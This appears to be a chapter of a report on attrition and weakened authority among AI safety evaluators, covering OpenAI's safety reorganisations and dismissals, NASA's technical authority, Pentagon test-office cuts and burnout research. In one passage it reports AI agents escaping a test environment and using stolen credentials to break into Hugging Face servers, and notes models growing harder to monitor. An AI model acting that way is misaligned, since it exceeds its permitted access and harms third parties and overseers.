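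A rough calculation shows how influence, outside pay and loyalty interact. Suppose preventing a dangerous launch is worth $1 million to an evaluator, and she thinks her job gives her a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year. That influence is worth $100,000 a year to her, so she turns down a job that pays $70,000 a year more. Then a reorganisation puts another layer of managers above her, and she thinks her chance has fallen to 5 per cent. Her influence is now worth $50,000 a year, so she will turn down the same job only if her loyalty is worth at least $20,000 a year to her. If a second reorganisation cuts the chance to 2 per cent, her loyalty has to be worth at least $50,000 a year.

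Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so their employer loses its best critics. But when an organisation may harm everyone, leaving doesn't protect the person who leaves. Someone who quits over a dangerous model is still exposed to its risks if the company releases it. Hirschman thought members of such organisations might stay too long, increasingly convinced that things would be worse without them. His example was the officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War. Colleagues came to treat them as resident doubters, whose objections were easy to discount because they were predictable. A safety team could similarly keep its staff for years without influencing anything.

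### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's reorganisations are the best documented. Since 2024, the company has closed three teams that worked on the dangers or purpose of advanced AI and merged its remaining safety teams with research.

OpenAI's Superalignment team began in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out how to control systems much more capable than people. The team could choose its own research, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It had no published power to stop a launch, so its influence depended heavily on getting that computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get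 enough computing power and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time.

Sutskever left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. It moved the remaining members to other research groups and said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic that August, so the researchers who had stayed lost another leader within three months.

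Some staff had already lost confidence in OpenAI's board. In November 2023 the board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he had already worried about the company's culture, but that the directors' removal more or less settled the matter for him. He also thought the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish. A researcher whose manager ignores a warning can still hope the board will act on it, but that is harder once the most sympathetic directors have gone.

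Weeks after OpenAI dismantled its Superalignment team, it announced a Safety and Security Committee that Altman would lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The committee at first made recommendations to the full board. That September, Altman left the committee, and OpenAI turned it into a board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release. This is more formal authority than Superalignment ever had, but it belongs to directors, who rely mainly on staff for information about a model.

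Lower in the organisation, individual managers could matter more than committees. One former senior OpenAI employee said anonymously that Aleksander Madry had been the only person in a safety role with any power before the company moved him from preparedness to AI reasoning. This is one person's opinion, but colleagues who rely on one influential manager to be heard can lose a lot when that manager is transferred.

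The AGI Readiness team advised executives on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who led it, resigned in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI offered to support his independent work. It moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and divided the other members among existing teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. They evidently agreed with him, but as an adviser he had no authority to make decisions or require them to act.

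Mission Alignment, an OpenAI team of six or seven people under Joshua Achiam, began in September 2024. OpenAI described it as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, though the two teams had quite different jobs. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 after 16 months, moved its members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". The company called this a routine reorganisation, which seems a fair description of the change in authority, since the team had no authority over launches. Employees who had seen two earlier safety groups disappear may still have seen it as more than routine.

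The merger of July 2026 affected far more people. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had been responsible for alignment, methods of training models to follow rules, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and Heidecke left. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI also kept a separate head of preparedness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Neither Engadget nor The Next Web gives Heidecke's own reason for leaving, so their reports don't show that he left in protest.

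Heidecke's teams did not make the final decision on launches before the merger either. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, staff tested a model for severe risks and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended what to do. Senior executives then made the decision, which the board's committee could reverse. The merger changed who managed the staff who did the testing.

In 2024, Leike, Sutskever and Brundage resigned before OpenAI broke up their teams, which suggests that the reorganisations did not drive them out. Achiam stayed when his team closed. Only the July 2026 reorganisation seems to have come before the leader's exit. The effect on ordinary team members may be larger, because they had chosen to work for someone who was no longer there, but nobody has published figures on how many left after each change.

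### The cost of frequent reorganisation

Ali and colleagues interviewed AI ethics staff and found that frequent reorganisation was one of three main obstacles to their work, along with launch deadlines and the demand for metrics. Ethics staff had little formal power, so they depended on knowing which engineers understood a product and would help them. When teams changed, it was harder to find those engineers and maintain relationships with them.

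Reorganisations can greatly reduce evaluators' influence even if nobody resigns. Suppose an evaluator needs six months to find the right engineers and win their trust. In a team that lasts two years, she would have full influence for 18 months. If the company reorganised every eight months, she would have it for only two months each time, or six months in two years. The six-month figure for building trust is invented, but the four changes at OpenAI fell within 26 months, and two of the gaps between them were only about five months long. The changes affected different teams, so few people would have gone through all four.

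Reorganisations are common throughout technology companies, and product engineers dislike them too. But engineers who own a piece of software can usually keep some authority when they move to a new team, because others need the software to work, while ethics specialists whose influence rests on personal trust keep less. Ali and colleagues argue that the career risk of raising a concern is even greater for people from marginalised groups. The researchers did not measure whether reorganisations led people to quit.

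### Resignations over authority and over the whole industry

OpenAI could have addressed Leike's complaint by giving his team more computing power and more influence over priorities. Some later resignations concerned problems that no reporting line inside one company could solve. The table's last column is a judgement based on what each person wrote, which may not include all their reasons.

| Who resigned | Main objection | Could more authority for safety staff have met it? |
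|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | The company's priorities | Largely |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Publication limits, and a wish for independence | In part |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The difficulty of acting on one's values | Unclear |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A race between companies | No |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | A culture of fixing problems after launch | Only if they could slow launches |

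Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team. In his resignation letter he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, at Anthropic and in society. He also mentioned pressure inside Anthropic, which may refer to disputes he chose not to describe, but he gave no example of managers overruling a safety finding. He planned to explore a degree in poetry, and the letter reads mostly as an explanation of a personal decision about how to live in dangerous times.

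Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and set out his reasons for quitting in an essay for The Atlantic. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

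Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He seems likely to have formed that view through his job. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his earlier work as leading transparency on the safety team. Someone who writes the report accompanying a launch sees all the shortcuts and has to explain them to the public, but has little obvious power over the date. A better reporting line might have helped if it had come with the power to postpone a launch. But he thought AI companies in general were too careless, so he might not have found what he wanted at a competitor.

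Coxon's case is the clearest example of a departure over the industry's direction. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. In his resignation thread, which NDTV quoted, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Even if Anthropic had put Coxon in charge of all its safety work, he would have had no control over OpenAI or developers in China.

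Anthropic's leaders engaged with Coxon's argument once he had made it publicly. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei had just published an essay arguing for a slower pace without a halt to training. A better channel for complaints would not have resolved their disagreement, which was about whether to keep building despite a danger they both recognised.

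People like Coxon can also make themselves heard by leaving, unlike the dissatisfied customer in Hirschman's simplest case, who leaves quietly and the firm has to guess why. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. Views don't measure how many people the posts persuaded, but they suggest that a researcher who wants to influence governments or rival companies may see resigning as more useful than writing internal memos for another year.

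Staff can also speak about the industry without leaving it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated incidents involving their models, and she attributed the pauses partly to growing concern about these risks. Executives can dismiss one critic on staff more easily than 1,300 people whose skills they need.

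### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, after an investigation of how they handled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into a serious incident that July, when its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

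OpenAI wrote that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but did not disclose what they were (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

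The researchers published their own account in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the board committee that can delay a release. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story about a less easily monitored kind of model to the press. Their explanations differ from person to person:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. He says OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. In the letter, the researchers say he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation.
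- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which includes being able to follow the reasoning a model writes out. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not do so. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

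OpenAI may have had good reasons for its decision that it cannot publish because the details could be confidential. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct favourably. OpenAI's general rules may also have been clear, and the staff may have honestly misjudged how they applied to a new kind of outside audit. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

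The effect on other staff does not depend entirely on who was right. If colleagues believe they can lose their jobs for talking to an auditor, and nobody tells them what they may say, they will share less. In Hirschman's terms, voice has become riskier. Korbak and colleagues write that former co-workers are now afraid to speak, but that staff could raise concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful even if the company's version of events is correct, because they would also make violations easier to prove.

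OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. He had written a memo about the risk that China would steal the company's secrets, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said the personnel department formally warned him for doing so. By his account, the company said it later dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his concerns, including those he took to the board. Both disputes involved staff who took safety information beyond their own managers. A company that wants to keep such people needs to tell them in advance who they may take it to.

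### Integration or independence

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July 2026 merger as a way to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This is a serious argument, because a team that first sees a model two weeks before release can recommend only a delay or a patch. To suggest a different training method, it has to be there when researchers choose one. Korbak had worked on finding out why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, which is hard to do without close contact with the people who train them.

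Integrating safety staff into the research organisation might also help their careers. They may find it easier to get computing time, work on prominent projects and win the respect of other researchers. They are also less likely to become permanent doubters whose objections everyone can predict.

Critics cited by The Next Web say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. When a test result threatens a launch, the evaluators and the model builders now take their disagreement to the same vice-president. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to separate work that is easy to measure from work that is not, which suggests a reason for concern. A manager responsible for both teams may neglect safety without intending to, and she also influences the evaluators' pay and promotion.

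NASA's space shuttle programme shows how much the independence of safety staff can depend on money and technical capacity. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the investigating commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters, but much of the safety staff at its field centres still depended on the shuttle programme for funding. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers worried about the damage asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

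The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's safety representatives had attended the relevant meetings but had not raised questions independently. It blamed the organisation's structure as well as individual timidity. The safety organisation relied on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not do detailed analyses of its own. Its staff could either approve the programme's conclusions or argue against people who nearly always had more information. The safety organisation looked separate on paper, but cost and schedule pressure could still affect its judgement.

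The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers. The authority would set technical standards, decide on every request to depart from them, analyse hazards and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. This was a much bigger proposal than moving some safety staff to another department, because the independent staff would have both the final say on standards and the expertise to use it.

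NASA adopted part of the idea. By early 2005 it had given the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. By 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA had replaced this arrangement with one that ran through the field centres. Technical authority now passes from the administrator through the chief engineer and centre directors to engineers who work closely with each project. Parallel lines of authority cover safety and astronauts' health. People with this authority are funded for it from outside the project and can appeal disagreements up to the administrator.

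This arrangement is less separate than the body the investigators had proposed. Centre directors want projects to succeed, partly because projects bring work to their centres. But the arrangement addresses Chen's concern about distance, since the engineers are close enough to understand the project, and it keeps their funding and right of appeal outside the project manager's control. An AI company could do something similar by seating evaluators with researchers while someone without launch targets decides their pay and promotion and hears their appeals. This would slow decisions and lead to more arguments about who is in charge.

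OpenAI already has some of these parts. Its board committee can delay a release, and Altman promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. But the committee's members are not full-time evaluators and could have the same difficulty as NASA's safety staff in arguing with people who know more. Outside evaluators need OpenAI's permission to see the models, although they don't depend on it for promotion. Even with both, OpenAI still needs a research organisation in which a junior evaluator can object safely, and someone inside the company to notice the problem first.

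Independent safety officials can still be overruled. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the risk that foam would damage it. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the following year, and O'Connor remained head of safety until 2011.

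## Workload, burnout and staff cuts

Evaluators need enough time to do their testing, even when they have a sympathetic manager and a right of appeal. When an employer cuts posts or leaves them empty, the remaining staff take over the cases, including some in fields they know little about. Their work may get worse, and some may leave because they are exhausted or no longer trust their own results, which leaves even fewer people to handle the cases.

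A hypothetical example shows how quickly a team can shrink this way. Suppose 12 evaluators check 36 systems a year, three each, and 10 per cent leave annually. Each additional system per person raises the exit rate by 10 percentage points. The employer cuts four posts, leaving eight people with 4.5 systems each and an exit rate of 25 per cent. Two leave in the first year, and the employer hires one replacement. The seven evaluators now have about 5.1 systems each, and their exit rate is 31 per cent. A year later, after one more hire, the team has about six people.

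The employer could stop the decline by hiring two people a year. It could also drop 12 of the systems, which would bring the load back to three each and the exit rate back to 10 per cent. This would cost nothing, but nobody would then check those 12 systems.

### The operational test office after May 2025

The Pentagon's operational test office lost staff and dropped programmes in the same year. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30. It previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Military Times (2025) instead reported 82 civilians before the order, and CBS News (2025) reported 118.

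GAO published the number of civilian posts in each part of the office before the order, just after it and seven months later.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
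| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column totals 89 posts, 37 short of 126. Military Times (2026) mentions two directorates that the office abolished, one for missile defence and related systems and one for policy and emerging technologies, and the missing posts may have belonged to them. The office got back 15 posts by January, 10 of them in space and cyber. Land warfare got one back and still had only about a quarter of its May total.

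The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173 in 2025. The list had held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. GAO's yearly figures show that 173 was the number left after the removals, although Breaking Defense treated it as the number before them. The Army's new rifle was among the programmes that lost operational testing oversight, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

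Before the order, the office had about 2.5 programmes per civilian (265 divided by 106). With 173 programmes and 30 posts, it had 5.8, which fell to 3.8 when posts recovered to 45. If the office had kept all 265 programmes, each of the 30 civilians would have had 8.8. These ratios are rough because the staff figures include administrators, who do not oversee weapons, and leave out military staff. With military staff included (12 reported before the order and 15 allowed after it), the office had 2.2 programmes per person before the order and 3.8 just after.

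Contractors affect the calculation more. The office had relied on an estimated 100 to 200 of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Hegseth's order ended their support within a week. Including contractors, the office had about one person per programme before the order.

Many of these contractors worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that also managed the office's raw test data. CBS News reported that its president, Norton Schwartz, told staff the Pentagon had terminated all their tasks for the office and the institute could not sustain its current size. The action officers lost access to the central test data for about two months. Senator Warren's office (2026), quoting GAO's audit, adds that they were trying to cover for colleagues who had lost their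 jobs at the time. They also had less secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

An average caseload doesn't show whether people's cases match their expertise. Action officers were covering programmes outside their fields, and the auditors found gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and protecting one's own. Two officers with four programmes each may do good work if both know the technology, but an officer who has spent her career on ships may not know which test result from a jamming system should worry her.

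The order also removed the top of the career ladder. The office used to have deputy directors in the Senior Executive Service, the highest tier of federal civil servants, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. Hegseth allowed the office only one member of that tier. Military Times reported that the office abolished the senior deputy posts and gave their duties to action officers, who had no supervisory rank and kept their existing jobs. The director told GAO he was trying to make the action officers' posts supervisory, though at a lower grade than the old deputy posts.

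According to the audit, the former deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes and provided continuity when directors or administrations changed. Their removal gives experienced testers two reasons to look for other jobs. Almost no senior posts remain for them to be promoted to, and generals may give less weight to a warning from a lower-ranking deputy.

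Staff also faced months of uncertainty. The office issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a government-wide pause on layoffs that November. Someone who kept their job in June could not know whether the next notice would apply to them, and a good tester could reasonably have spent that summer applying for other jobs.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth said an internal review had found functions that were redundant, non-essential or not required by law. He thought these slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, roughly 80 per cent of the office's budget of about $377 million. In a statement quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon said the decision would return the office to its statutory oversight role and show more trust in the military services, which have their own test teams.

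The case for the cuts has some merit. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who valued the office's work, called it "burdensome" and said its scope had grown over the years, so scaling it back "might make some sense". GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. An office that checks another organisation's test plans can ask for more detail than it needs, and every request takes engineers' time. In November 2025 Hegseth openly accepted the trade-off, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

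William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, objected that the services' own testers may lack the influence to get a fault fixed. He said the operational test office has more influence because Congress and the press read its annual report. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. Both were defending a system they had worked in or alongside. Kendall had too, but he was more willing to see it shrink.

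The Pentagon could have strengthened its case by publishing the analysis behind the order, but by May 2026 it had supplied none, according to Senator Warren's office. The testing office had also missed a congressional deadline for a report on how the changes affected testing. GAO found that other organisations in the department may have cut civilian staff since January 2025 without doing the legally required analysis. Without such analysis, outsiders cannot tell which of the lost functions duplicated other work and which nobody else was doing.

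It is also hard to tell how many removals from the oversight list did any harm. Some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, though its reasons may have had more to do with its staffing than with the weapon. The office also oversaw few of the "middle tier" programmes, a fast-growing category that skips parts of the normal process to reach troops sooner. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. Action officers feared that the services would use this route to avoid realistic tests.

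### Whether the cuts led to more resignations

GAO's audit supports the first part of the cycle, in which fewer people take on heavier and less familiar caseloads and do less thorough oversight. It did not confirm that any weapon reached troops with an undocumented fault. Outsiders have had more difficulty looking for such a case since the summer of 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office had taken all its public reports off its website.

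There seems to be no published count of people who resigned from the office because of the extra work. Its posts increased from 30 to 45, so the cuts did not start a continuous decline. Congress may have helped. It passed a law requiring budget requests large enough for the office to do its job, and in January 2026 lawmakers added a non-binding statement of support, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026).

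Research on ordinary companies gives some reason to expect resignations after layoffs. Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*, compared firms and found that voluntary turnover was higher after downsizing. The increase was smaller at firms whose procedures employees were likely to see as fair. Trevor and Nyberg measured actual departures, which most research on burnout does not. But firms that lay people off are often in trouble, and employees may leave because of the trouble rather than the workload.

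### The testing workforce in the 1990s

The Pentagon had cut its testers before, when it halved the workforce that develops and buys weapons and supplies after the Cold War. That workforce fell from about 460,000 people in 1990 to about 230,000 in 1999, according to a 2000 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general. The value of its purchasing fell by only about 3 per cent over the same period, and the number of purchasing actions rose from 13.2 million to 14.8 million, so the average rose from 29 actions per employee to 64. Many of the organisations in the audit reported that they examined purchases less closely, and several had difficulty keeping staff.

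The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported in *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2008) that the Army had almost eliminated its military staff for developmental testing. The Navy had cut its developmental testers by about 10 per cent and the Air Force by about 15 per cent. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still designing a weapon, so they can reveal faults early enough to fix cheaply. The board was also concerned that about half the programmes in recent operational tests had failed to show that they were both effective and suitable for use in the field, mainly because of poor reliability.

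The board blamed more than staff cuts. In the same years the Pentagon had dropped many of its technical standards and handed more testing to contractors, and the board thought the most important remedy was better engineering from the start of each programme. So it is impossible to say how many of the failures a larger test workforce would have prevented. Still, the sequence fits the idea that with fewer testers early on, more faults surface in late tests, when they are expensive to fix.

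The lack of a confirmed failure one year after Hegseth's order is weak evidence that the 2025 cuts were harmless, because a weapon can take ten years to develop. The Pentagon made its deepest reductions in the 1990s, but the board's report came only in 2008, and Congress created a new senior post for developmental testing in 2009. In the 1990s, the Pentagon also still had a well-staffed operational test office to find faults that earlier testers had missed.

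### The standards institute and the cybersecurity agency

Staff at the US AI Safety Institute had reason to fear for their jobs in early 2025. In February, Axios reported that NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, was preparing to dismiss all its probationary employees, which would gut the institute. The dismissals in March were much narrower. NIST let go of 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, and 42 of them worked in offices that supported the semiconductor industry (Axios, 2025).

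Larger losses followed through resignations and deferred departures. By January 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 posts in a year, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its workforce shrank by 17 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the federal civilian workforce, according to the American Institute of Physics. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which sets and tests computing standards, lost about 89 people, roughly 24 per cent of its staff, and had 289 left.

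One team there improved its performance anyway. It checks whether commercial encryption products are trustworthy enough for government use, and it had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. The team has begun to automate some of the work of junior staff, who used to read hundreds of pages for each product. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said the progress came "in spite of the loss" and that the backlog would be even shorter if the people had stayed. Much of the improvement may have come before 2025. Still, the case shows that a smaller team does not always produce less, especially where software can take over routine checks.

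The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks from hackers, shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, a fall of 28 per cent (MeriTalk, 2026). According to an internal report, at least 998 people had resigned, lost their jobs or transferred, including 65 whom the government had forced to move to other agencies.

At a congressional hearing in January 2026, CISA's acting head, Madhu Gottumukkala, gave the agency's 2025 attrition rate as about 7.5 per cent, below the government-wide 9.25 per cent (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). That would mean about 250 departures from an agency of 3,300 people. The rate presumably leaves out large groups, perhaps people who accepted government offers to resign. Anyone comparing agencies by their official attrition rates would have concluded that CISA was unusually good at keeping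 staff.

Gottumukkala also told the hearing that "we have the staff that we need". Two months earlier he had written to employees that about 40 per cent of posts in key mission areas were vacant, according to a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. The statements are hard to reconcile, though an agency with a narrower mission may need fewer people overall and still lack particular specialists.

In March his successor, Nick Andersen, told Congress that the agency had 1,000 vacancies and that six members of a highly technical team that hunts for intruders had resigned on a single day, The Record reported. Evidence of actual departures from a stretched specialist team is rare in this field. But a government shutdown was under way, with about 60 per cent of the agency's staff on furlough and the rest working without pay. The six probably left because of some mixture of workload, missing pay and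 general uncertainty.

The agency then began to rebuild. In September 2026, about 250 prospective employees were awaiting clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Geller (2026) described the same effort in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. The parent department hoped to recruit about 600 people in all, or two for every three employees lost in 2025. Meanwhile, the administration's 2027 budget proposal would have eliminated nearly 900 more posts, which might well have made candidates wonder how long their jobs would last.

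AI was among the subjects the agency neglected. Its chief AI officer left in 2025 and it had not replaced her by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency also did not receive early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Nobody has yet shown how much the staff losses weakened the agency's work. In an August 2026 letter published by Representative Walkinshaw's office (2026), five House Democrats asked GAO to investigate because "little is known" about the effects.

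### Caseloads, burnout and the intention to leave

Burnout is exhaustion and cynicism about one's work, usually with a feeling of achieving little. The clearest measurements of how it rises with caseload come from hospitals, where researchers can count patients per nurse. Aiken and colleagues (2002) surveyed 10,184 nurses in Pennsylvania and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 23 per cent higher odds of burnout. Among nurses who were both burned out and dissatisfied, 43 per cent intended to leave within a year, compared with 11 per cent of those who were neither.

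Those are intentions, and many people who intend to leave a job are still in it a year later. In a meta-analysis by Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner (2000), the correlation between intending to quit and actually quitting was about 0.38. Intention was one of the best predictors, but it accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in who left. Some employees change their minds, find nothing better or cannot afford to go. Others leave without having planned to after a recruiter contacts them.

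#### Cybersecurity analysts

The same caution applies to surveys of cybersecurity teams. Tines, which sells automation software for security work, surveyed 468 analysts in 2022. Seventy-one per cent reported some burnout and 64 per cent said they were likely to change jobs within a year. Tines did not track how many changed jobs, and it has a commercial interest in showing that analysts have too much tedious work.

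Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2015) studied the problem more closely in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*. A researcher worked for six months as an analyst in a company's security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks around the clock. The paper describes a cycle of burnout that can start without staff cuts. Managers who doubt analysts' skills give them repetitive tasks and strict procedures, so the analysts learn little and the managers see no reason to trust them with more. The researchers did not measure how many analysts resigned because of burnout.

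If this also happens in AI evaluation, an employer could reduce burnout by changing the mix of work as well as the amount. An evaluator who runs the same tests on every new model might stay longer if they spent half the week designing better ones. A short-staffed team is likely to cut that design time instead, because only the routine tests have deadlines.

#### Responsible AI staff

The evidence on responsible AI staff consists mostly of interviews. Melissa Heikkilä's MIT Technology Review article *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (2022) describes how Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google, took medical leave after her therapist recognised that she was burned out. Others in the field told Heikkilä about similar strain. Medical leave is a measurable event, unlike an intention, but these personal stories are too few to establish how common it is.

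*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites earlier interview research suggesting that fairness reviews and bias checks often went to women and minority staff as unpaid additions to their normal jobs. Managers did not always notice this work, and it could lead to burnout. A company that counts only its full-time ethics staff would miss this workload, and if someone doing the extra work resigned, it would record only the loss of an engineer. These interviews, like those behind much of Deng and colleagues' review, are more useful for explaining why people are unhappy than for estimating how many leave.

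#### AI red-teamers

Red-teamers attack an AI system to find out how it fails, and some spend their days producing and labelling disturbing material. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Most of their organisations offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said that staff had to "take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health", and another compared repetitive labelling of harmful content to spending hours as the subject of a psychological experiment.

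The red-teamers were also outnumbered. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior defending engineers, and in another organisation the red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most tests came after developers had built the product, when a serious finding could delay the launch. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the defenders ought to win because that would avoid trouble. Exhaustion may be easier to bear when findings lead to repairs, and some of these red-teamers had reason to doubt that their findings would.

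Ren and colleagues report one account of staff leaving, from a red-teamer at a technology company. She said that men on her team who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography had moved to other work or left. One who resigned had told her the material was affecting his sex life. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. The study did not measure departures or ask a standard question about intending to leave, and its 17 participants, recruited partly through one another, cannot represent red-teamers in general.

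If those managers were right, attrition on the team would have fallen while the work stayed just as harmful. An employer that judged workload by resignations alone would have counted this as an improvement. Asking staff about their health and recording their transfer requests would give earlier warning, and employers could limit the hours anyone spends on such material. AI companies could also publish how many models each evaluator has to test in a year, which none appears to do.

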